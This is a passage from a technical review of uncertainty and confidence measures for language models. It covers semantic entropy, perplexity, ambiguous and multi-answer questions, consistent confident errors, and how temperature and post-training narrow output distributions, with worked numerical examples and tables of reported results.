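CoCoA requires a lot of computation because it draws several samples for each question. Vashurin and colleagues therefore trained a small network to predict, from the language model's internal activations, how much a greedy response would disagree with the samples. Training the network requires samples but no correct answers, and afterwards the system generates only one response per question. For Llama, this version had PRRs of 0.449 on question answering, 0.502 on translation and 0.358 on summarization, all slightly lower than the full method's.

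### Choosing, accepting and declining

Choosing among several answers to one question requires a response-level score, because U(x) is the same for every candidate. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) uses such scores to improve self-consistency, a method that samples several chains of reasoning and returns the most frequent final answer. The paper weights each chain's vote by the model's confidence in that chain. Suppose three chains for the bridge question end in 1934 with a confidence of 0.3 each, and two end in 1931 with 0.8 each. The plain vote returns 1934, but the weighted vote returns 1931 by 1.6 to 0.9. Weighting all five votes by the question's uncertainty would still return 1934. In tests with nine models on four datasets, the weighted vote with the best confidence score matched plain voting with over 40% fewer chains on average.

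The best-calibrated confidence score was the least useful for this weighting. The paper suggests this is because the usual metrics compare answers to different questions, while voting requires separating right from wrong answers to the same question. It therefore proposes a metric called within-question discrimination, which measures only how well a score makes that separation. Majority voting also often misses a correct answer that is already among the samples. To address this, *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model to rank the candidate answers by five features instead of relying on one confidence or uncertainty score.

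A system also needs a response-level score to decide whether to accept a response, unless it always picks the response in the same way. With the same penalties as before, 10 for an error and 5 for a referral, Chow's rule sets the threshold at 0.5. Suppose each year's share of the bridge samples is its true probability of being correct.

| Policy for the bridge question | Expected cost |
|---|---|
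| Refer the question | 5.0 |
| Give a random sample | 4.6 |
| Draw a random sample, but refer the question if the sample's agreement is below 0.5 | 3.6 |
| Always give the most common answer, 1931 | 3.0 |

A system that uses only U would accept whichever sample it drew, because 1 − U is 0.54, and its loss would be 4.6. Checking the sample's own agreement reduces the loss by 1.0, because the system then rejects 1934 and 1887. Choosing the best answer first reduces it by another 0.6. The decision then depends on one fixed response, so that response's risk of 0.3 is a property of the question.

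These savings depend on agreement between responses being a good guide to correctness. Xiao et al. (2025), in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, tested several versions of this assumption on eight datasets for question answering, summarisation and generating database queries. The assumption often held, and their confidence scores based on similarities between responses could outperform the closest existing methods.

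In theory, once a system has a fixed way of choosing its response, it should decide whether to decline based on that response's own risk rather than the average risk, but the evidence is less clear. Daheim, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk*, compared the two on German–English translation with small models that they trained from scratch. For each sentence, they computed either the expected utility of the chosen translation (its average similarity to the other candidates) or the average expected utility of all the candidates. Both were useful for deciding when to abstain, but the average over all candidates did slightly better.

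One possible reason is that the system picks the translation with the highest estimated utility, and that estimate tends to be too high when there are few candidates. An average over all candidates doesn't have this selection bias. The advantage was largest with beam search, which keeps only the most promising partial outputs at each step. Beam search candidates are not random draws from the model, so neither number estimates the risk under the output distribution. Abstention worked better with randomly sampled candidates.

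A system that has to decide before it generates anything can use only a question-level score. Chen and colleagues compared their question-level score, the probability that the model responds that it can answer, with scores that require a generated answer. For Qwen2.5-14B on grade-school mathematics problems, their score had an AUROC of 0.668 and took 0.3 seconds per question. Sequence probability had an AUROC of 0.685 but took 25.1 seconds, and semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.600 and took 151.8 seconds. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method is still less accurate than answer-level scores.

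The time saved matters when the system can run a search or use a larger model instead of answering directly. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues let a model with 3.8 billion parameters answer trivia questions directly when the question's score was above a threshold and consult search results otherwise. At some thresholds, the system made fewer searches without losing accuracy. A score computed after the answer could also trigger a search, but only after the system had spent time generating that answer. The system could still use a response-level score to decide whether to accept an answer it had generated.

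## Rewordings, several right answers and ambiguous questions

Responses can vary even when none of them is likely to be wrong, because they may be different wordings of one answer or different right answers. A model may also settle on one reading of an ambiguous question and give responses that agree but are likely to be wrong. In each case, entropy and the probability of the response can both mislead about how likely the response is to be wrong, even if they move in opposite directions as the convention requires.

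### One answer in several wordings

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question in four wordings, each with a probability of 0.225, and a wrong answer with a probability of 0.1. The entropy is 2.27 bits over texts but only 0.47 bits over meanings. The text that the user sees has a probability of 0.225, but its meaning has a probability of 0.9. The two entropies differ by the uncertainty about wording:

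H(texts) = H(meanings) + average entropy of the wording within each meaning.

Here the last term is 0.9 × log₂ 4, or 1.8 bits, and it has no bearing on whether the answer is right.

The bridge question, where each year has only one wording, has an entropy of 1.16 bits and a top probability of 0.7. The question with four wordings has an entropy of 2.27 bits and a top probability of 0.225 over texts, or 0.47 bits and 0.9 over meanings. At either level, the question with the higher entropy has the lower top probability, so the convention holds for this pair. It fails when someone combines entropy over texts with confidence in a meaning, because both 2.27 bits and 0.9 are higher than the bridge question's figures. Min-entropy does not help, since over texts it is also higher for the question with four wordings (2.15 bits against 0.51).

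Computing semantic entropy starts with sampling M responses. A second model then judges whether each response follows from each of the others, and two responses go into the same group if each follows from the other. *Why Don't You Know?* gives the usual formula, here in bits:

U = −Σ (mₖ/M) log₂ pₖ, summed over the groups.

Here mₖ is the number of samples in group k, and pₖ is the sum of the sequence probabilities of the texts in it. If nine of ten samples give the right answer and include all four wordings, while the tenth is wrong, the score is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or 0.47. If the nine happen to include only three of the wordings, pₖ for the right answer falls to 0.675 and the score rises to 0.84.

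Samples of long responses miss nearly all the possible wordings. If ten samples all mean the same thing but their texts have a combined probability of one in a million, the formula gives 20 bits. This may explain the semantic entropies above 100 that Huang and colleagues reported for GPT-3.5. Replacing pₖ with the group's share of the samples, or rescaling the sums to add up to 1, gives 0 bits in the ten-sample example.

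The grouping can wrongly separate answers that agree or merge answers that differ. "It opened in May 1931" implies "It opened in 1931", but not the reverse, so a strict test puts them in different groups. If this splits the right answer into two groups of 0.45 each, semantic entropy rises from 0.47 to 1.37 bits. If the second model instead treats 1931 and 1934 as equivalent, the entropy falls to zero, which hides real doubt about the year. The second model's judgements can also be inconsistent. If response A matches B and B matches C, but A does not match C, the groups depend on the order of comparison.

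Semantic density measures confidence in one response as its average closeness to the sampled responses, weighted by their length-corrected probabilities, without sorting them into strict groups. The closeness of two responses is 1, minus the probability that they contradict each other, minus half the probability that neither contradicts nor follows from the other.

Vashurin and colleagues point out that a model can also give very different probabilities to responses with the same meaning. They argue that sums of these unstable probabilities often predict quality less well than simpler scores. When they evaluated the most probable of several samples, semantic entropy had a higher prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) than entropy over texts in all nine combinations of model and task, but only by 0.002 to 0.040. Perplexity, which uses only the response shown and does no grouping by meaning, did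 better than semantic entropy in all nine.

### Long and short responses

Perplexity's advantage in those experiments comes largely from its correction for length. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a five-token response has a sequence probability of 0.59 and a 20-token response has 0.12, but both have a perplexity of 1.11. Entropy over texts also varies with length, because it averages the negative log-probabilities of whole responses.

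Averaging over tokens can also hide uncertainty about the answer itself. Suppose the model answers the bridge question with a 20-token sentence in which 18 tokens are certain and the other two give the year. If that year is 1887, which has a probability of only 0.1, the sentence has a perplexity of 1.12. The two-token answer "1931" has a perplexity of 1.20. Perplexity therefore rates the long sentence with the least probable year as more certain than the short answer with the most probable one, while sequence probability ranks them the other way round.

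Which distortion matters more depends on how much lengths vary. In Vashurin and colleagues' tests, perplexity had a higher PRR than sequence probability in eight of the nine combinations. For Falcon 3 7B on questions, perplexity scored 0.627 and sequence probability 0.343. But *Why Don't You Know?* asked for short one-sentence answers, and sequence probability did slightly better there, at 0.580 against 0.556. The SAR (Shifting Attention to Relevance) score gives more weight to the tokens that matter most for the meaning, such as the year. In Vashurin and colleagues' tests, it had a higher PRR than semantic entropy on questions and translation, but a lower one than perplexity throughout.

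### Several right answers

Grouping answers by meaning cannot help when the right answers have different meanings. If someone asks for a prime number below 12 and the model gives 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 equally often, it is always right, but the entropy is 2.32 bits whether it is computed over texts or meanings. Each answer has a probability of 0.2 and agrees with 20% of the samples, so the uncertainty score from sample agreement is 0.8.

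All these scores measure how likely the model is to give a different answer next time. Variation is evidence of error only when the question has one right answer, because then two different answers cannot both be right. A model that guessed at random among five years for the bridge, one of them correct, would be right only 20% of the time, but it would get the same scores as the model that always names a prime. Some questions even call for low certainty. A model that simulates a fair die, for example, should give each number a probability of one-sixth. Toney and Wails, in *Certain but not Probable?*, similarly argue that token probabilities and entropy may be inadequate measures of certainty where the outcomes have known theoretical probabilities.

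Asking the model whether a given answer is correct avoids this problem in principle. When the model judges the answer 7, the other primes do not compete with it for probability. P(True) can be near 1 for all five answers, so the five confidence scores can add up to nearly 5. High uncertainty and high confidence then occur together, and both are accurate because they measure different things. This works only if the model can check the answer and interprets "correct" as "an acceptable answer" rather than "the only acceptable answer".

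Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, explain mathematically why the usual scores work with one right answer and fail with several. They compare the model's distribution over meanings, p, with a true distribution, t:

cross-entropy(t, p) = H(t) + KL(t ‖ p).

The entropy H(t) is the aleatoric part. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(t ‖ p) = Σ t log₂(t/p), measures how far the model's distribution p is from the true distribution t. They treat this divergence as the epistemic part. With one right answer, H(t) is zero and the divergence is −log₂ of the probability the model gives that answer.

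High entropy then guarantees a large divergence. With eight possible answers and an entropy of 2 bits, no answer, including the right one, can have a probability above 0.63, so the divergence is at least 0.67 bits. Low entropy does not guarantee a small divergence on a single question, because the model may be confident in a wrong answer. But a model with a low average loss cannot make that mistake often. If the entropy is below 0.29 bits, the top answer has a probability of at least 0.95. If that answer is wrong, the right one has a probability of at most 0.05, and the loss is at least 4.3 bits. With an average loss of 0.4 bits, at most 9% of all questions can be such errors. If 60% of questions have low entropy, these errors make up at most 15% of the low-entropy questions.

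Neither argument works when a question has several right answers. For the model that gives each of the five primes a probability of 0.2, the divergence is zero if the true distribution is the same, and 2.32 bits if only one of the five answers is right. Its output distribution is the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only this distribution can distinguish the two. The proof does not rule out a score that also uses the content of the question, as a direct judgement does.

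To test this, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with a known true distribution, which they estimated by counting how often each fact appears in English Wikipedia. For the components of the fire triangle, they found 31 mentions of heat, 32 of fuel and 25 of oxygen, or shares of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. They built two sets, of 468 and 2,553 questions, from the existing collections MAQA and AmbigQA, and tested six open models released in 2024 and 2025. They measured the probability that a score ranks two questions correctly by divergence, where 0.5 is chance.

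| Score | TriviaQA, one right answer | MAQA questions | AmbigQA questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Sequence probability | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |

Iterative prompting measures how much a model's answers change after it sees earlier answers in the prompt. It was designed for questions with several right answers, but it did no better than the other scores. Small networks that predict the divergence from the model's internal activations reached only 0.56 to 0.64 on the MAQA questions across the six models. At the highest levels of ambiguity, many scores ranked the questions worse than chance.

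Despite these results, the scores may still be useful for detecting wrong answers, because a model can have high divergence without making errors. Suppose a model asked for a prime answers 7 with a probability of 0.96 and gives each of the other four primes 0.01. It is always right, and its entropy is only 0.32 bits. But if the true distribution is uniform, the divergence is 3.0 bits, more than for a model that gives all its answers equally often. Tomov and colleagues' metric penalises a model that can produce several right answers but nearly always gives the same one, which would not matter to a user who needs only one prime.

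### A comparison on matched questions

*Why Don't You Know?* tests the scores against correctness instead. Goloburda and colleagues took questions with several right answers from MAQA and made three versions of each. One version has a single right answer, another accepts any of several answers, and the third omits a detail that the user would have to supply. For example, a question about the two main factions in the English Civil War became a request to name one of them. An ambiguous version might ask when "that building" was built without saying which building it is. GPT-5 drafted the questions, and human annotators checked them all, rewriting 218 of the 592 ambiguous drafts and rejecting 26. The final set has 539 triplets.

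The main experiment used four open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Llama 3.3 70B) and GPT-4.1. The models asked for clarification on at most 3.5% of the ambiguous questions. Any other response to an ambiguous question counted as wrong. The table shows the PRR for nine of the 16 scores, averaged over the five models.

| Score | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, plus ambiguous | All three types |
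|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Perplexity | 0.556 | 0.372 | 0.415 | 0.372 |
| Entropy over texts | 0.587 | 0.425 | 0.439 | 0.426 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Agreement among all samples | 0.555 | 0.394 | 0.372 | 0.336 |
| Agreement with the response given | 0.511 | 0.386 | 0.358 | 0.320 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
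| CoCoA with sequence probability | 0.596 | 0.422 | 0.447 | 0.410 |
| Verbalised confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

All 16 scores did worse on average when questions had several right answers, but the effect varied widely between models. Several scores improved slightly for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B. For Llama 3.3 70B, the performance of semantic entropy fell from 0.743 to 0.237. Goloburda and colleagues suggest that a small model may have learned only one of the right answers and repeat it, while a larger one has learned several and spreads its probability over them. If so, these scores become less reliable on such questions as models learn more.

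Verbalised confidence fell the most, although by the argument about primes it should be the least affected. For GPT-4.1, it dropped from 0.855 to 0.295. The model got only 28 single-answer questions and 44 multi-answer questions wrong, so a few errors can change these figures a lot. But Llama 3.3 70B made more errors, and its figure dropped even further, from 0.764 to 0.076. A possible reason is that a wrong answer to a "name one" question is usually something the model would put on the list, so asking again does not expose the error.

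Goloburda and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 with the five scores that need only text, and these newer models did better in this respect. For GPT-5.4, verbalised confidence fell from 0.625 to 0.475 with several right answers, while agreement among samples fell from 0.690 to 0.269. On all three types of question together, verbalised confidence had a PRR of 0.542 for GPT-5.4 and 0.422 for GPT-5.6, compared with 0.385 and 0.277 for the best score based on samples.

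### Ambiguous questions

Ambiguity can lead to too little variation in a model's answers instead of too much. Suppose a town has a road bridge from 1931 and a railway bridge from 1887, and users who ask when "the bridge" was built are equally likely to mean either. A model that always assumes the road bridge answers 1931 every time. Its entropy is zero, its sequence probability is 1 and its samples agree completely, but it gives the date the user wanted only half the time. A model that gives each year half the time has the same accuracy and an entropy of 1 bit. The entropies differ because the first model always assumes the same bridge and the second does not.

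Goloburda and colleagues found that scores showed less uncertainty for answers to ambiguous questions than for wrong answers to clear ones. They describe this as ambiguity deflating uncertainty, which is true only relative to wrong answers to clear questions. GPT-4.1 never asked for clarification, so 539 of the 567 responses that counted as wrong in the mixed test were answers to ambiguous questions. Sequence probability had an AUROC of 0.729 in that test, so answers to ambiguous questions usually looked less certain than right answers to clear ones.

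The effect of ambiguity on verbalised confidence again depends on the model. Adding ambiguous questions lowered its PRR only from 0.437 to 0.415 for Gemma 3 12B and from 0.625 to 0.577 for GPT-5.4, but from 0.855 to 0.305 for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1's stated confidence evidently tracked correctness well on clear questions, but it was often high on ambiguous questions that the model had no way of resolving.

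If ambiguity changes what a score means, telling an error predictor which questions are ambiguous should help. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, tested this with five open models and six scores. Their baseline is a small network that learns to predict errors from one or more scores. One of their extensions uses two such networks, one for ambiguous questions and one for clear ones, and combines them as

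(1 − a) × (prediction for clear questions) + a × (prediction for ambiguous questions).

The value of a is either the true label (0 or 1) or a probability from a separate ambiguity detector. The table gives the PRR for Qwen3-14B.

| Questions and scores | Baseline | With true labels | With predicted ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.471 | 0.513 |
| AmbigQA, iterative prompting | 0.014 | 0.058 | 0.078 |
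| AmbigQA, all six scores | 0.555 | 0.575 | 0.571 |
| TriviaQA, semantic entropy | 0.641 | 0.673 | 0.759 |
| TriviaQA, iterative prompting | 0.204 | 0.196 | 0.568 |
| TriviaQA, all six scores | 0.787 | 0.788 | 0.795 |

Predicted ambiguity often helped more than the true labels did. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest this is because a probability carries more useful information than a yes-or-no label. But the detector can also use other scores and the model's internal activations, so it probably supplies information about errors that is largely unrelated to ambiguity. That would explain why, with iterative prompting on TriviaQA, the true labels did not improve the PRR but predicted ambiguity raised it from 0.204 to 0.568.

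One of their examples raises the same doubt. A network that used only semantic entropy estimated a 73.8% chance of error on a question about the number of levels in Pac-Man, which has more than one defensible answer. Adding predicted ambiguity reduced the estimate to 0.0%. But the detector's ambiguity score was 0.53 for the Pac-Man question and 0.44 for a clear question about the lines in a sonnet, a difference that seems too small to account for the change.

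The effect of true ambiguity labels is a cleaner measure of what ambiguity adds. Adding these labels to all six scores raised the PRR by 0.020 on AmbigQA and 0.001 on TriviaQA. Adding them to semantic entropy alone raised it by 0.050 on AmbigQA and 0.032 on TriviaQA. The TriviaQA labels came from a language model and may be unreliable. Staliūnaitė and colleagues say about 16% of TriviaQA questions are ambiguous, but the accuracies they report imply that the labels marked nearly half of the questions as ambiguous.

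Ambiguity does not always make errors more likely either. Their third dataset has yes-or-no questions, and either answer counts as right when the evidence conflicts. The true labels for these questions therefore identify answers that will count as correct, and adding them to all six scores raised the PRR from 0.499 to 0.967. An error predictor has to learn to distinguish questions where any of several answers is acceptable from those where the user has a particular one in mind.

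### Clarifying the question

Another approach is to remove the ambiguity before measuring uncertainty. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, have a model write several clarifications of a question, answer each clarified version, and average the resulting distributions. They then split the entropy of the average:

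H(Y | x) = I(Y; C | x) + average of H(Y | x, C).

Y is the answer, C the clarification and x the original question. The mutual information, I, measures how much the answer depends on the clarification, and Hou and colleagues treat it as the uncertainty caused by ambiguity. The last term is the entropy that remains once the question has been clarified.

For the town with two bridges, suppose the model answers 1931 with probability 0.9 and 1934 with probability 0.1 when the question specifies the road bridge. When it specifies the railway bridge, the model answers 1887 with probability 0.9 and 1890 with probability 0.1. The averaged distribution is (0.45, 0.05, 0.45, 0.05), with an entropy of 1.47 bits. One bit comes from not knowing which bridge the user means. Clarifying the question removes that bit, leaving 0.47 bits, and raises the top probability from 0.45 to 0.9. The method can also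 detect ambiguity that sampling answers to the original question misses. If the model always answers 1931 to that question, the entropy of its answers is zero, but the average over the clarified versions still has an entropy of 1.47 bits.

Clarifying a question restores the link between low uncertainty and a probably correct answer only if the clarified question has one right answer. The prime question is already clear, so the mutual information is zero and all 2.32 bits of entropy remain, which the method would attribute to a lack of knowledge. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that this interpretation assumes that ambiguity in the question is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty. The method also depends on the model generating the right clarifications, and a model that has no information about the railway bridge will not suggest it.

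Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) make that dependence explicit in *What Is a Clarification?* by distinguishing the answers a question allows from those a particular model knows. A question about who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book* has one answer for the 1967 film and another for the 2016 film, but a model may know only one of them. Under their definition, a valid clarification must have exactly one answer, which must also be a valid answer to the original question.

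Their method, CircleClar, asks the model to list possible answers, write a clarification for each, and then answer each clarified question several times. It keeps an answer only if the model reliably gives it again in response to the clarified question. The system abstains if no answers remain, answers if one remains, and asks the user to clarify if several remain. Using four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5, they tested whether each method could detect that the model itself knew at least two valid answers. CircleClar did best overall, while most earlier methods, including Hou and colleagues' score, were close to chance. This does not refute Hou and colleagues, who set out to detect ambiguity in the question rather than in what a model knows about it.

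Tang and colleagues note that a model can also return reliably to a wrong answer, and CircleClar would keep it. Their rule for asking the user to clarify can also lead to unnecessary questions. A system that knew all five valid answers to the prime question would ask, although any of them would do.

In medicine, details missing from a question can make the answer unsafe. In *Mind the Ambiguity*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite clear medical questions as vague ones, then tested how well different scores distinguished the two versions. Across four open models and three datasets, semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.45 to 0.62, while a linear classifier trained on the model's internal activations reached 0.89 to nearly 1.00. The classifier needs no sampled answers and adds little time, while semantic entropy took 10 to 26 seconds per question.

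The classifier may have succeeded partly by recognising the style of the rewrites, since the same procedure produced all the vague questions. On AmbigQA, where the ambiguity occurs naturally, Staliūnaitė and colleagues found that activations from Llama 3.1 8B reached only 0.71 to 0.73, compared with 0.54 for semantic entropy.

Liu and colleagues then used the classifier to decide when to ask for clarification. They replaced the questions it flagged with the original clear versions, which raised accuracy by an average of 9.5 percentage points. With Qwen 2.5 7B on one dataset, accuracy rose from 48.6% to 59.4%. Real users' clarifications might be less complete than the original questions.

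None of these experiments compares an uncertainty score with a confidence score before and after clarification. *Why Don't You Know?* provides indirect evidence, because each of its ambiguous questions is a single-answer question with a detail removed. Semantic entropy and sequence probability both predicted errors better on the clear questions alone than on the clear and ambiguous questions together. The two scores could still rank individual clear questions differently, because entropy also depends on how the model spreads its probability over the wrong answers.

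## Consistent, confident and wrong answers

Suppose the bridge opened in 1931, but the only page about it in a model's training data misprints the year as 1934. The model might then give 1934 a probability of 0.98 and 1931 a probability of 0.02, for an entropy of 0.14 bits, and answer 1934 in all ten samples. Uncertainty is low and confidence is high, as the convention requires, but the answer is wrong.

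Agreement between the two scores is not evidence that either is right, because both come from the same output distribution. With two possible answers, the top probability determines the entropy, so computing the entropy adds no information. With more answers, entropy adds information about the alternatives, but it still describes only what the model is likely to say next, so evidence of the misprint has to come from another source.

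### Errors that every sample repeats

Many errors do show up as variation between answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates when asked three times for Kalai's birthday. But when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", the same model answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials, and the correct answer is 1. Answers split between two values have an entropy of at most 1 bit, which is lower than for the bridge question in earlier sections, even though all ten were wrong.

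Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the extreme case, in which the model's greedy response is wrong and 15 further samples all have the same meaning as it. They call these self-consistent errors. They tested how well several scores separated right answers from these errors and, separately, from errors that varied between samples. The table gives the range of AUROCs for four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on science and trivia questions.

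| Score | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Classifier on the model's activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same, plus a second model's activations | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost directly from how Tan and colleagues selected the errors. They chose errors with no variation in meaning, so right answers could hardly vary less. Token probabilities and P(True) also became much worse at detecting errors, and these results are more informative because neither score was used in the selection.

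Tan and colleagues counted varying and self-consistent errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer varying errors than smaller models, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors, which sampling cannot detect, therefore make up a larger share of a larger model's errors. If a small model makes 30 varying and 10 self-consistent errors per 100 questions, and a larger one makes 10 of each, that share rises from a quarter to a half even though the larger model is more accurate. Tan and colleagues suggest that models repeat errors because of misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training, but they tested neither explanation.

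### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

A model that repeats a wrong answer may have learned the wrong fact. To exclude such cases, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues looked for confident errors on questions that the same model could answer correctly (*Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, 2025). *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) extended the experiments to more prompts and more ways of preventing errors.

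Both papers counted an answer as known if the model gave it all six times, once with greedy decoding and five times at a temperature of 0.5. In *HACK*, the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B passed this test on about 66% of TriviaQA questions and 31% to 35% of Natural Questions. For most of the other questions, they never gave the right answer.

The researchers then put new text before the known questions. In the first paper, one version was a child's request for help with a school project. Another, written with deliberate spelling mistakes, described two students taking a hard test that they only needed to pass. *HACK* added personas, ordinary requests for help and instructions to be accurate. After a prompt asking for "truthful and meticulously accurate" responses, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox.

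Across these prompts, the models got 4% to 6% of the known TriviaQA questions wrong and 7% to 14% of the known Natural Questions. The new text may not have caused all of these errors, because the knowledge test included three example questions in the prompt and the later prompts included only one.

To find the confident errors, Simhi and colleagues used three measures: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable first tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the cut-off that best separated equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The share of errors on the certain side of the cut-off was 10% to 40% in the first paper and 9% to 43% in *HACK*.

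These percentages are shares of the errors, not of all answers. With ordinary requests, Mistral 7B answered about 9% of the known Natural Questions incorrectly, and 40% of these errors counted as certain by first-token probability. It therefore gave confident wrong answers to roughly 3.6% of the known questions. For TriviaQA, the figure is about 0.9%.

Whether an answer counts as "certain" also depends on the cut-off. In one test of Mistral 7B, the cut-off for first-token probability was only 0.5, so the model was not necessarily nearly sure of every error counted as certain. Where right and wrong answers have overlapping scores, any useful cut-off leaves some errors on the certain side. The results show that these scores cannot separate all the errors from the right answers.

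Each certainty score describes the output distribution for one prompt. A model can answer "polar bear" with high certainty after one prompt and "Arctic fox" with high certainty after another, so comparing answers across prompts can reveal a conflict that repeated sampling from one prompt misses. This works less well for confident errors, because they recurred across prompts more often than other errors did. For Mistral 7B on Natural Questions, the sets of confident errors from two types of prompt overlapped by 41% on average, compared with 14% for randomly chosen errors.

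Simhi and colleagues also tested ways to prevent the errors. Declining to answer when certainty was low missed many of the confident errors, as expected, since these were selected for high certainty. More surprisingly, prompting methods prevented the smallest share of confident errors, even though asking the model to reflect on its answer, for example, does not use a certainty score.

Classifiers trained on the model's internal activations did better, and training one mostly on confident errors improved the result by a few percentage points. The published version of the first paper likewise reports that Simhi and colleagues did best with such a classifier. This suggests that the activations contain some information about these errors that the output probabilities do not.

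Another experiment in *HACK* supports the claim that the models knew the answers. Simhi and colleagues shifted the models' activations during generation away from the average for wrong answers and towards the average for right ones. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions but only 5% to 7% of the errors on questions the model had never answered correctly. The shift supplied no facts about the individual questions, so it presumably helped the model use what it had already learned.

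### How sampling settings change the spread

Lowering the temperature reduces the spread of a model's answers without changing what the model has learned, as the bridge question showed. At a temperature of T, the decoder raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The next table applies this to two one-token answers with original probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4.

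| Temperature | First answer | Second answer | Entropy of the sampled answer (bits) | Chance that ten samples agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.89 | 2.5% |
| 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 16% |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

At a temperature of 0, the uncertainty computed from samples is zero, but the answer's original probability is still 0.6, which anyone with access to the token probabilities can read. A question with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, sampled at a temperature of 1, has both more confidence than this one (0.9 against 0.6) and more measured uncertainty (0.47 bits against 0). This apparent exception to the convention comes entirely from the difference in temperature.

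Using the same temperature for every question does not remove the problem, because temperature can change which question has the higher entropy. In the earlier example, the five-way split (0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) had an entropy of 1.77 bits and the even two-way split had 1 bit. At a temperature of 0.5, the even split stays the same, but the five-way split becomes (0.9, 0.025, 0.025, 0.025, 0.025) and its entropy falls to 0.67 bits. The question with the more probable top answer now has the lower entropy, which matches the convention.

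Temperature also affects which answers the experiments above count as consistent. Both Tan and colleagues and Simhi and colleagues drew their test samples at a temperature of 0.5. If a question has two possible answers and the model gives one a probability of 0.8 at a temperature of 1, that probability rises to 0.94 at 0.5. All 15 of Tan and colleagues' samples would then give that answer 40% of the time, up from 3.5% at a temperature of 1. All five of Simhi and colleagues' samples would give it 74% of the time, up from 33%. Some "self-consistent" errors and some "known" answers may therefore come from questions on which the model gives substantial probability to another answer at a temperature of 1.

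### How later training narrows the distribution

After a model learns to predict text, developers usually train it further to follow instructions, produce responses people prefer and solve problems correctly. This post-training changes the token probabilities themselves, so the distribution remains narrower even at a temperature of 1.

Hu and colleagues review evidence that each stage of training, from fine-tuning on example responses to training on preferences, reduces the variety of a model's outputs. When asked for a random number from 1 to 10, GPT-4o may answer 7 more than 60% of the time. Its answers then have an entropy of at most 2.24 bits, compared with 3.32 bits if every number were equally likely. They also cite work in which models told that a coin lands heads with a probability of 0.7 could state that figure, but their sampled flips did not match it. A model can therefore have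 a narrow distribution of answers without having information that favours one of them.

Hu and colleagues also cite evidence that reinforcement learning worsens calibration when it rewards answers only for being right or wrong. For example, suppose a model gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and these are their true chances of being correct. If it samples in those proportions, it is right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. If it always gives the first answer, it is right 60% of the time. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one therefore favours moving all the probability to the first answer. Entropy then falls to zero and the first answer's probability rises to 1, but that answer still has a 40% chance of being wrong. The original probability of 0.6 can't be recovered after this training, although it can be after lowering the temperature.

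The same reward makes a model less likely to answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues point out that most benchmarks give no credit for that answer, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that abstains when uncertain.

Simhi and colleagues found signs of narrowing on factual questions. With the child's request, about 20% of the base Mistral 7B model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. After instruction training, about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9. A new cut-off can offset some of this change if right answers also become more probable. *HACK* used a separate cut-off for each model. After instruction training, the share of Mistral's errors on Natural Questions that counted as certain fell from 40% to 29% when certainty was measured by first-token probability, but rose from 20% to 31% when it was measured by semantic entropy.

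### Comparing a model with other models

If a model always gives the same wrong answer, another model may give a different one. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (Walha, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to measure such disagreement. The method splits entropy as Hou and colleagues' formula does, but uses different models instead of clarifications of the question. The models' average entropy counts as aleatoric uncertainty, and the mutual information between the answer and the choice of model counts as epistemic uncertainty. If one model always answers 1931 and another always answers 1934, each has zero entropy, but their combined answers have 1 bit of entropy, all of it epistemic.

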